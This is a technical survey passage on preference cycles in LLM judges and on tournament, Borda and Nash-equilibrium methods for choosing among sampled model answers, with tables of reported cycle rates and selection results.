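Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction and had a judge compare every pair. They ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the judge's probability of preferring one answer over the other.

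Their hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three results violate transitivity, counting any average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They also report this percentage without the tie band, which leaves only strict cycles. Their soft measure uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each win probability from the other two, then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between the prediction and the judge's actual probability. The divergence is zero when the judge's probabilities fit the formula exactly, and it can be positive even without a cycle.

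| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo: with ties | Strict cycles | Soft measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo: with ties | Strict cycles | Soft measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 1.1% | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.2% | 0.259 |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 1.9% | 0.263 |
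| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 (all close) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 2.0% | 0.263 |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models being compared were close in quality. Even then, strict cycles appeared on only 23 of the 805 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, had inconsistency rates of 21% to 23%, almost entirely because of ties. Its verdicts often reversed when the answers swapped positions, so the average over both orders landed near 0.5.

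A low rate of strict cycles doesn't make a judge good. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the more extreme example of a judge that makes up a new random ranking each time and compares all the answers by it.

### How much comes from position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, and each pair is shown once in random order, the verdicts are coin flips and a quarter of all triples form cycles. If each pair is shown in both orders and the verdicts are averaged, every pair scores exactly 0.5 and the cycles disappear.

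With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the verdicts from both orders instead of using one random order cut the number of violations by 17% to 44%. The reduction was smallest for the three closely matched models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the number rose slightly because averaging turned many of its verdicts into ties.

For the closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three verdicts in both answer orders on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of these 217 showed a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause of violations but not the only one, though for this triple the evidence of another cause is a single instruction. The figures also can't distinguish bias from noise, because a judge is most likely to change its verdict with the order when two answers are nearly equal.

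Reducing position bias didn't always reduce violations. When GPT-4-Turbo had to write out its reasoning before deciding, the number of instructions with stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but violations increased from 68 to 153 and strict cycles from 23 to 47. Noise is a possible explanation, because 152 of the 153 violations involved at least one verdict that changed with the order. Giving the judge a checklist of questions about the instruction, without written reasoning, lowered violations only from 68 to 64. Combining the checklist with written reasoning produced 177 violations. Xu and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist.

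### Whole models instead of single answers

Xu and colleagues also compared 20 models, averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. None of the 1,140 triples of models formed a strict cycle. When they instead used a single verdict per pair, in random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Smaller inconsistencies remained even with the averaged verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Such differences can change the rankings on a leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed opponent. Only four of the 20 models kept the same rank regardless of which model was the opponent.

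Averaging over hundreds of instructions hides cycles that affect only a few of them. Decoding-time methods choose between answers to a single prompt, so the cycle rates for individual instructions are more relevant to them.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Later studies cover newer judges. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four mid-sized models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports how many samples contain a cycle, and *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many answers belong to cyclic groups.

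| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1 | Triples of summaries in a strict cycle, judged on coherence | 0.8%, 1.4%, 2.2%, 4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | The same four | Documents with at least one cycle | 33% to 67%, depending on judge and criterion |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout, Gemini-2.5-flash | Testable triples in a cycle | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
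| *Voting with the Graph* | State-of-the-art judges of 2025 | Samples with at least one cycle | Up to 6.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Answers in a group connected by wins and ties | 68% |

Cycle rates are much higher for documents than for triples because each document's eight summaries make 56 triples. If 0.8% of triples were cyclic, independently of one another, 36% of documents would contain at least one cycle. For coherence, Llama-3.1-70B had cycles in 33% of documents. The same calculation for Mistral-Small gives 90%, but the actual figure was 50%, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. In the worst document, 30% of triples were cyclic, more than coin flips would produce on average.

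Gupta and Kumar say that this concentration is not random noise, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the violations as sparse noise. Noise can also produce concentrated cycles, because the triples share comparisons and one odd verdict can complete several cycles. A document whose summaries are nearly equal also gives the judge more chances to give an odd verdict.

Jahan and colleagues leave out triples in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, so their rates are higher than they would be if they counted every triple.

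The 68% for Qwen2.5-Max is the least comparable figure. Yu and colleagues treat a verdict that changes with the order of the two answers as a tie, and they group answers together if a chain of wins and ties leads from each one to every other. If seven answers have a clear ranking, but the verdict on the best and the worst depends on their order, that one tie puts all seven in the same group, and they all count as non-transitive.

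These studies don't show whether judges are becoming more consistent, because they use different tasks and count different things. None of the rates comes from the strongest models of 2026. The rates are also mostly for answers written by different models, whereas Best-of-N compares answers from the same model, which are probably closer in quality. Cycles may therefore be more common in Best-of-N.

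### Individual people

In the classic 1969 experiment on circular choice, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles in which the larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Some people chose the larger prize when the chances were similar but the better chance when the difference was large, so their choices formed a cycle. Later re-analyses, including one by Iverson and Falmagne, attributed much of the apparent cycling to ordinary variation in people's choices.

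In a commentary on Kalenscher and colleagues' study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) discuss two ways to allow for variation in a person's choices. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the options that the person picks more than half the time from each pair to follow a single ranking. The random preference model assumes that the person has a complete ranking whenever they choose, but that this ranking can change from one choice to the next. Such a person is mathematically like a group of people who each have their own ranking, so their most frequent choices can still form a cycle. No single score can then represent their preferences, even though they are consistent at every moment.

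The review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that analyses of many datasets have found relatively few violations of transitivity. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, participants who compared the importance of different motives were intransitive on 8% of triads. They were also intransitive on 2.6% of triads when they ordered ages, heights and weights, which can't really be circular, so some of the 8% is probably error as well. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students who could also declare ties had an average violation rate of 4%. About 60% of the students had no violations, but the least consistent one reached 55%, roughly what random answers would produce.

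### Human comparisons of model answers

There is much less evidence about people who compare language model answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied its tests of logical consistency to human evaluators and found enough instability to call human annotation an unreliable gold standard. This result concerns how consistently people judge, and doesn't show that the majority preferences of a large group are cyclic.

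Most preference datasets can't show how often preferences run in cycles, because they contain only two answers per prompt. The dataset from Jahan and colleagues has 1.3 million human comparisons for about 300,000 questions, but nearly all come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still received a higher score. Comparisons based on one score per comment can't form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

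### Noise, bias and conflicting criteria

Yu and colleagues expect cycles in two situations. In one, the answers differ by less than the judge can reliably detect. In the other, each answer is best at something different, such as rigour, vividness or richness of detail. If a judge prefers whichever answer wins on two of these three criteria, the criteria can produce a cycle just as the three people in the previous section did. Yu and colleagues argue for these explanations but don't measure how many cycles each causes.

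Position bias adds a third cause, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | What happens on closer examination | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise between near-equal answers | The cycle disappears as independent verdicts accumulate | More comparisons, or treating the answers as tied |
| Judge bias | The cycle disappears when the order or another irrelevant feature changes | Averaging over orders, or a different judge |
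| Conflicting criteria or groups | The cycle persists with clear majorities | Deciding how to weigh the criteria or groups, or a method that accepts cycles |

Repeating the same prompt may not remove noise from a language model judge, because with deterministic settings the judge can make the same mistake every time. An operator has to vary the order, the wording or the judge instead.

Explicit criteria can help if the judge applies different standards in different comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* attributes inconsistent judgements to this problem and finds that judges became more consistent when they wrote their own rubric, a list of criteria, before judging. But a rubric with several criteria still needs a rule for combining them, and a majority vote among the criteria can create a cycle.

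*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It compared models on three measures at a time, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and counted one model as better than another if it did better on at least two of the three. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among models. Collecting more data wouldn't remove such a cycle, because the models really do rank differently on different measures. The search covered every combination of three from six measures, so the result doesn't show how often a typical combination would produce a cycle.

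### Training a judge on data without cycles

Yu and colleagues also tried to train a more consistent judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models and looked for cyclic groups among the answers to each question. Within each group, they ranked the answers by their number of wins and ties, then removed the verdicts that contradicted this ranking. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the remaining data, about 80% of the original.

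On average, 50.5% of answers belonged to cyclic groups when this model was the judge, compared with 64.3% for the same model trained on all the data. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the drop depended on which verdicts were removed.

Filtering made the judge more consistent, but its agreement with human majorities rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, and on one of the five training sets it didn't change. Filtering also removes evidence of genuine cycles along with the errors, because it forces every cyclic group into a ranking.

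### Is a score good enough?

If cycles are mostly noise, a program can average the noise away and use a single score. *Voting with the Graph* treats cycles as signs of random error and removes the comparisons that cause them.

Most of the strict cycle rates are no higher than a Bradley–Terry judge could produce by chance, and nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's violations among closely matched models involved a verdict that changed with the order of the responses. Scores also work well for ranking whole models. When Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons between all 20 models and adjusted for answer length, the rank correlation with a human leaderboard was 0.964, compared with 0.950 for AlpacaEval, which ranks models by comparing each with the same opponent.

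Gupta and Kumar add that repairing cycles didn't make rankings agree more closely with human rankings. But they ranked only eight systems, and the repair changed the agreement by at most one pair in either direction, so this test could hardly have detected a benefit.

Other findings are compatible with both explanations. Cycles are most common among models of similar quality, where noise matters most. But answers in a real cycle also have similar average win rates, because each beats one and loses to another. Pokharel and colleagues prove that under a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, the share of cyclic triples shrinks as the number of items grows. When they tested language models that prioritised homeless households and emergency patients, the share stayed roughly constant. However, they varied the number of cases by taking random subsets of the same comparisons, which leaves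 the expected share unchanged whatever causes the cycles.

The noise explanation is also largely untested for groups of people. None of these studies tested for cycles in majority preferences by having many people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the theorem by Liu, Long and colleagues concerns small panels. Even if each person's choices were consistent, a population could be divided like the three people in the previous section.

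How much a cycle matters depends on the size of its majorities. If each answer beats the next with probability 0.52, only slightly more than half of judges would prefer the answer that beats the one returned, so a score is good enough. If the probabilities are two thirds, then whichever answer the program returns, two thirds of judges would have preferred one of the others. An operator can check this by having several judges compare a few answers to the same prompt in both orders, and seeing whether the majorities around each cycle stay well above one half as more verdicts come in.

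## Choosing by comparison: tournaments and Borda scores

A program can also choose among answers by comparing them in pairs, without scoring any of them. It draws N answers from the reference model, as in Best-of-N, then asks a judge which answer in each pair is better. *Joint Consistency* (2026) calls such a verdict a comparative signal, because the judge sees both answers in the same query. The program then needs a rule for choosing one answer based on these verdicts.

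### Four selection rules

The simplest rule is to keep a running champion. The program compares the first two answers, then compares the winner with the third, and so on to the end of the list. Single elimination instead pairs up the answers, drops the losers and repeats with the winners. When the number of answers is odd, one advances without a match (a bye). Both rules take N − 1 comparisons for N answers, because each comparison removes one answer, but single elimination can run all the matches of a round in parallel.

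A round robin compares every answer with every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The program returns either the answer with the most wins (Copeland's rule) or the one with the highest Borda score, which is its average probability of beating the others. With 128 answers, a round robin takes 8,128 comparisons and single elimination takes 127. Judging each pair in both orders, to counter position bias, doubles both counts.

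*Joint Consistency* also describes Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry scores. Elo ratings change after every comparison, so they depend on the order of the matches. After a complete round robin, Bradley–Terry scores lead to the same choice as counting wins.

The table shows what each rule achieves with eight answers, if every verdict matches the majority preference and no pair is tied.

| Rule | Comparisons | If a Condorcet winner exists | If none exists |
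|---|---|---|---|
| Running champion | 7 | Returns it | Result depends on the order, and may lose to six of the other seven |
| Single elimination | 7 | Returns it | Result depends on the bracket, and may lose to four of the others |
| Round robin, most wins | 28 | Returns it | Result beats at least four of the others, but several answers may tie |
| Round robin, Borda score | 28 | May miss it | Result has the best average against these candidates |

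A Condorcet winner never loses a match, so no order or bracket can eliminate it. Another candidate can still have a higher Borda score, because Borda scores also count the size of each majority. In the earlier example with five labellers, the Condorcet winner Z has a Borda score of 0.6, while X scores 0.7 because of its unanimous win over Y. However, a Condorcet winner can't have the lowest Borda score, since its score is above one half and the average over all candidates is exactly one half.

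The other three rules also give a guarantee when there is no Condorcet winner. If A, B and C form a cycle but each beats all the other candidates, these rules always return A, B or C. Only another of the three can knock one of them out, and each has more wins than any outsider. Borda scores don't guarantee this, because an outsider can make up for narrow losses to the three with large wins over other outsiders.

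### How the bracket decides a cycle

In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.7. With three replies, single elimination has one first-round match and one bye:

| Reply with the bye | First match | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

The reply with the bye always wins. Adding a fourth reply that loses to all the others removes the bye, but the winner still depends on the first-round pairings, because whichever of A, B and C meets the fourth reply in that round wins the tournament.

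If the bracket is drawn at random, each of the three replies wins a third of the time. But this isn't a good mixture, because a policy that always answers A would beat it 57% of the time. In a round robin, each reply wins once, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. Borda scores break the tie in favour of A.

### When single verdicts are unreliable

Real judges sometimes get a comparison wrong, and these errors affect some rules more than others. Suppose one of eight answers beats each of the others with probability 0.9, and the program asks for one verdict per match. In single elimination, this answer must win three matches, so its chance of winning the tournament is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Under the running champion rule, its chance is 0.90 if it comes last in the list but only 0.48 if it comes first, with an average of 0.65 over all positions. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) conjectures that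 among all knockout formats, a balanced bracket is best for the strongest player and one match per round is worst. It proves the second claim in a special case.

Repeating each comparison makes the result more reliable. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of methods that learn from noisy comparisons, describes a knockout algorithm with a guarantee for this. With probability 1 − δ, it returns an answer that wins against every other with probability at least 1/2 − ε. Ignoring constants, the number of comparisons it needs is

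(N/ε²) × (1 + log(1/δ))

which is about 3,200 for N = 8, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This makes it impractical for choosing a single reply to a user.

The guarantee also assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X must beat Z by at least the larger of those two majorities. This rules out cycles. In the running example, no reply meets the guarantee for an ε below 0.1, because even C, whose worst defeat is the narrowest, loses to B 60% of the time.

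### Judges trained on pairs

PairRM, the ranking model from *LLM-Blender* (2023), takes a prompt and two answers as one text and predicts which is better. *LLM-Blender* uses it to filter out weak answers, and a second component then merges the best ones into a new answer.

PairRM takes both answers as input together, so it can learn cyclic preferences, but it needs a separate pass through the network for every pair. Zhang and colleagues point out that its output can depend on which answer comes first. Shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but does not remove it.

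*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) describes PairJudge, a pairwise reward model for choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. The model is trained on the PairJudge-432K dataset and selects solutions through knockout tournaments.

A model can also judge its own answers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a single model both to write answers and to distinguish them from an expert's. It then judged a single-elimination tournament among its own solutions to problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41.3% of the problems with one attempt and 53.6% when a tournament chose among 16 attempts. Much of this gain may come from having 16 attempts, which would help any reasonable selection rule.

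Seeing both answers together doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained pairwise and Bradley–Terry models on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model picks the better of two answers. The pairwise version built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the Bradley–Terry version. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the figures were 81.2% and 79.1%. But with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the pairwise version was right only 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the Bradley–Terry version was right 65.5% of the time.

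### Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments

Guan and Du draw eight answers and run a single-elimination tournament with untrained judges. In each match, five prompted language models compare the two answers, each on one aspect such as logical soundness, domain knowledge or calculation errors. Each judge compares the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, the program assigns its vote at random. A judge may also abstain. The answer with more votes advances.

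They tested the method on five tasks, using answers written by Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B. Two tasks were sets of competition mathematics, AIME and HMMT, and a third was a multiple-choice subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The other two required a legal chess move and the best chess move, with a chess engine rating the move chosen for the second task in pawns. The method scored highest in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The exception was legal chess moves with Gemini, where taking the most common answer scored 99.0% and the tournament scored 98.7%.

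The next table shows the results for GPT-5.2, in percent except in the last row. "Approvals" means that the same aspect judges saw one answer at a time and voted yes or no. "General judge" means that the tournament was the same, but the judge simply decided which solution was better, five times per match.

| Task | Most common answer | Reward model | Approvals | Tournament, general judge | Tournament, aspect judges |
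|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 66.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| HMMT | 26.9 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Legal chess move | 52.7 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| Best chess move (pawns) | 1.87 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

Comparing answers wasn't enough by itself, as the tournament with a general judge did worse than approvals on all five tasks here and on four of the five with Gemini. Five verdicts from one judge tend to share mistakes that judges asked different questions are less likely to share. Comparison helped when Guan and Du combined it with separate aspects. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the advantage over approvals was statistically clear in seven of ten cases. They didn't run this test for Qwen.

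The tournament's better results take more computation. With eight answers, it needs 70 queries that each contain two solutions, compared with 40 queries of one solution each for approvals. Each round must also finish before the next can start.

The tournament format affected results less than the choice of judge. Double elimination, which removes an answer after two losses, takes 14 or 15 matches for eight answers. A Swiss tournament, which pairs answers with similar records in each round, takes 12. On the chess tasks, neither was consistently better than single elimination. Redrawing the bracket also made little difference. GPT-5.2's accuracy on AIME stayed between 80.7% and 84.0% over five random brackets.

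On legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, a round robin that returned the answer with the most wins reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for single elimination. At least one of the eight answers was correct on 80% of the problems, so the round robin closed more than half of the gap between single elimination and the highest accuracy possible with those answers, but it used four times as many comparisons. Guan and Du conclude that single elimination captures most of the available information. That may be true per comparison, but an operator who cares mainly about accuracy could reasonably choose the round robin.

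These tests provide little evidence about preference cycles. Guan and Du report that 89% to 98% of triples of answers were transitive, but they measured this for each aspect judge separately. A majority vote decides the matches, and it can be cyclic even when each judge's preferences are transitive. Four of the five tasks also have answers that are either right or wrong, so a cycle among several correct solutions would do no harm.

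The aspects can also encode a user's preferences. Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness on the mathematics problems and gave it three votes. The chosen solutions became 8% to 16% shorter, with at most three fewer problems solved correctly in any test. The user can change the weights without generating new answers, but someone still has to choose them.

### Guarantees when answers are acceptable or not

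Tournaments have a strong guarantee when every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* studies this case without assuming an existing reward model. Its method uses sets of answers labelled acceptable or unacceptable to train a comparator, which picks the acceptable answer from a pair containing one of each. For a new prompt, the method draws k answers, runs a round robin and returns the answer with the most wins.

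If the comparator is right about every mixed pair and at least one of the k answers is acceptable, the program returns an acceptable answer. Suppose B of the answers are unacceptable. Each acceptable answer beats all of them, so it has at least B wins. An unacceptable answer loses to every acceptable one and can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins. The verdicts between two acceptable answers, or between two unacceptable ones, can be random or even cyclic without affecting this result.

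Single elimination gives the same guarantee with only k − 1 comparisons, because an acceptable answer can lose only to another acceptable answer. This helps explain why the bracket made so little difference in Guan and Du's tests.

The theory also determines how many draws are enough. If the reference model writes an acceptable answer with probability at least γ, and the program may fail with probability ε, it needs about

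k = (1/γ) × log(2/ε)

draws. For γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this is 15. The round robin then makes 105 comparisons, and the proof allows the comparator to misjudge a mixed pair in at most one of every 2,100 random pairs. If exactly a fifth of answers are acceptable, this means being right on about 99.85% of mixed pairs. The aspect judges of Guan and Du were right on 78% to 92%. The proof asks for more than is strictly necessary, because it counts any mistake as a failure, even one that wouldn't change the winner.

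Comparisons between answers can be easier to learn than labels for single answers. In an example from the theory, the possible answers to a prompt have an order, and all answers up to some cut-off are acceptable. The cut-off varies unpredictably between prompts, and the reference model writes only the last acceptable answer and the one just after it. For a new prompt, nobody can predict whether a particular answer is acceptable, but choosing between two answers is easy because the earlier one is always at least as good. A score that decreases along the order would also work, so the example counts against learning yes-or-no labels but not against scores in general.

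The guarantee's assumption excludes the hard case of cyclic preferences. If only one or two of A, B and C are acceptable, some unacceptable reply beats an acceptable one because the preferences run in a circle, and this contradicts the assumption. The theory therefore allows the cycle only if all three replies are acceptable or none is, and then it doesn't matter which one the program returns.

### The General Preference Model

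The General Preference Model, by Zhang and colleagues, makes a round robin much cheaper. As mentioned earlier, it gives each answer a list of numbers, or embedding. The numbers come in pairs, (u₁, v₁) to (u_m, v_m) for answer y and (u₁', v₁') to (u_m', v_m') for answer y'. The log-odds that y beats y' are

λ₁(u₁v₁' − v₁u₁') + … + λ_m(u_mv_m' − v_mu_m')

The weights λ are nonnegative and depend only on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs of numbers can represent different qualities, such as helpfulness or creativity, whose importance varies between prompts.

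Swapping the two answers changes the sign of the log-odds but not their size, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities for the two orders therefore add up to one, and the model has no position bias. An answer compared with itself gets log-odds of zero, or a probability of 0.5.

The network computes each answer's embedding separately, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of answers, as it does for an ordinary reward model. For 128 answers, it makes 128 passes, and the 8,128 comparisons then require only simple arithmetic. PairRM would need a pass for each comparison.

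To test whether the model can learn cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, using circular rules based on qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They trained a General Preference Model and a Bradley–Terry model from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The General Preference Model predicted every test comparison correctly on all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 62.9%. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three. If the tests covered all three equally, its accuracy could not have exceeded 67%.

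The test used new pairs of answers, but the answers came from the training data. The test therefore shows that the network can represent and learn cycles, but not how well it predicts them for unfamiliar answers. The cycles were also artificial, so the result isn't evidence that people have cyclic preferences.

The General Preference Model also did better on RewardBench, with an average accuracy of 82.3% compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry when both started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain was only 1.3 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues tried several embedding sizes and report the best result for each base model, which makes the gains look somewhat larger. RewardBench compares isolated pairs of answers, which can't form a cycle, so the improvement must come from something other than modeling cycles, perhaps from embeddings being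 easier to train than single scores.

### Comparisons inside a tree search

Monte Carlo tree search normally follows one path per simulation and sends a number back up the tree, but a comparison needs two paths. *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2018) introduced a version that uses comparisons. Each iteration of that version, as *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) explains, selects a subtree that branches in two at every step, compares the paths through it and stores the results. For paths of n nodes, the subtree has 2ⁿ − 1 nodes and 2ⁿ⁻¹ paths. With n = 10, one iteration covers 512 paths instead of one.

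This search doesn't represent preference cycles either. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* shows that it arrives at a transitive policy even when the preferences are circular, because the tree's structure introduces a bias that breaks the cycle. The running example shows how this can happen. A and B share their first token, so the search compares them after that token, and A wins. It then compares A with C at the root, and C wins, as in a knockout tournament where C had a bye. If B and C had shared their first token instead, A would have won.

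*LLaMA-Berry* (2024), a system for olympiad-level mathematics, turns comparisons into scores that tree search can use. A pairwise model first judges which of two solutions is better. The program then assumes transitivity, so if solution 1 beats solution 2 and solution 2 beats solution 3, it records that solution 1 beats solution 3. Each solution's score is the number of solutions it beats, directly or through such a chain. This "Enhanced Borda Count" ignores the size of each win, unlike the Borda scores above. The program breaks ties between two solutions using the pairwise model's probabilities for that pair.

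Transitivity is a sensible assumption for mathematics, where a correct solution should beat any incorrect one. Inferring results from chains of comparisons also lets the program rank solutions it has never compared directly. But in a cycle, every reply beats every other through some chain, so A, B and C get the same score. The tie-break can't rank them either, because it uses the direct comparisons, which form the same cycle.

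A single mistake can cause this. Suppose eight solutions have a clear ranking, and the pairwise model's only mistake is to prefer the worst to the best. Chains of preferences then lead from every solution to every other, so all eight scores are equal. Counting only direct wins would preserve most of the ranking, with the best two solutions tied at six wins each.

Converting comparisons to one score per answer discards the information about which answer beat which. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to the running example reproduces the Borda scores of A, B and C, but it predicts that A beats both B and C. If that were true, the Nash policy would always return A, but in the actual cycle it returns A only one time in seven. The scores are the same in both cases, so a search that stores only the scores can't determine which policy is right.

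## Computing an equilibrium over sampled answers

A program can compute a Nash policy if it keeps the result of every comparison instead of one score per answer. A Nash policy is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. Hosseini and colleagues propose two ways to compute one with a fixed language model. Both draw answers from the reference model, compare all pairs, and look for an equilibrium among those answers.

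### The game and the duality gap

In the game that defines the Nash policy, two players choose policies π and π'. The first player's payoff is the win rate P(π ≻ π') and the second's is 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so one player can gain only at the other's expense. For this game, von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

In the running example, where A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.7, the Nash policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. To check this, let each reply compete against the mixture:

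- A wins (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3)/7 = 0.5 of the time.
- B wins (1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6)/7 = 0.5 of the time.
- C wins (1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5)/7 = 0.5 of the time.

An opponent that mixes the replies wins an average of these rates, which is also one half.

When three replies beat each other in a cycle, each reply's Nash probability is proportional to how far the win probability between the other two is from one half. B beats C with probability 0.6, C beats A with probability 0.7 and A beats B with probability 0.9, so the Nash probabilities of A, B and C are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

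The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this ideal:

gap(π) = max P(π₁ ≻ π) − min P(π ≻ π₂)

where the maximum and minimum run over all opponents. The two terms describe the same strongest opponent, so the gap equals 2 × (that opponent's win rate) − 1. It ranges from 0 to 1. The reference model in the example has a gap of 0.16, because A beats it 58% of the time. Always answering A has a gap of 0.40, because C beats A 70% of the time.

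*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) also defines a duality gap for the game with a KL penalty on both players. A policy with zero gap in that game can still have a positive gap in the plain game, which has no penalty. In the example, the penalised equilibrium at β = 0.1 loses to C often enough that its gap in the plain game is 0.13.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first used this game to train models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering the goal, in 2023. Munos and colleagues then added the KL penalty and Nash-MD, an algorithm that finds the penalised equilibrium.

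Nash-MD has to avoid the endless cycling that occurs when one repeatedly replaces the policy with the best reply to it. At each step, it blends the current policy with the reference model and uses the blend as the opponent:

opponent ∝ π^(1−ηβ) × π_ref^(ηβ)
next policy ∝ opponent × exp(η × P(y ≻ opponent))

The step size η shrinks over time. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), so at β = 0.1 it is at most 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The bound doesn't depend on how rare any answer is, but it assumes that the preference function is known exactly and that the program can set each answer's probability separately.

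Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the Nash policy is the same as a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. The rule assigns each candidate a probability instead of choosing a single winner.

They tested this on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model whose only task was to name a favourite colour. Simulated voters supplied 2,048 comparisons of red, green and blue. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with SPO, a self-play method that Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024. When three of five voters ranked blue first but red had the highest Borda score, the RLHF copy learned to answer red and the SPO copy blue. When the voters' preferences formed a symmetric cycle, the SPO copy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF copy always answered green.

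The RLHF result depends on a negligible KL penalty, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger penalty would have preserved some variety, but that variety would have come from the original model's tendencies. The experiment confirms that training can reach the equilibrium in a problem with three one-word answers, but it doesn't show how close training comes on long text.

### Best-of-Nash

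Best-of-Nash is the more direct of the two decoding-time methods:

1. Draw N answers from the reference model.
2. Ask a preference model for the probability that each answer beats each other one.
3. Find the probabilities for the N answers that make the mixture's worst win rate against any of them as high as possible.
4. Return one answer at random according to these probabilities.

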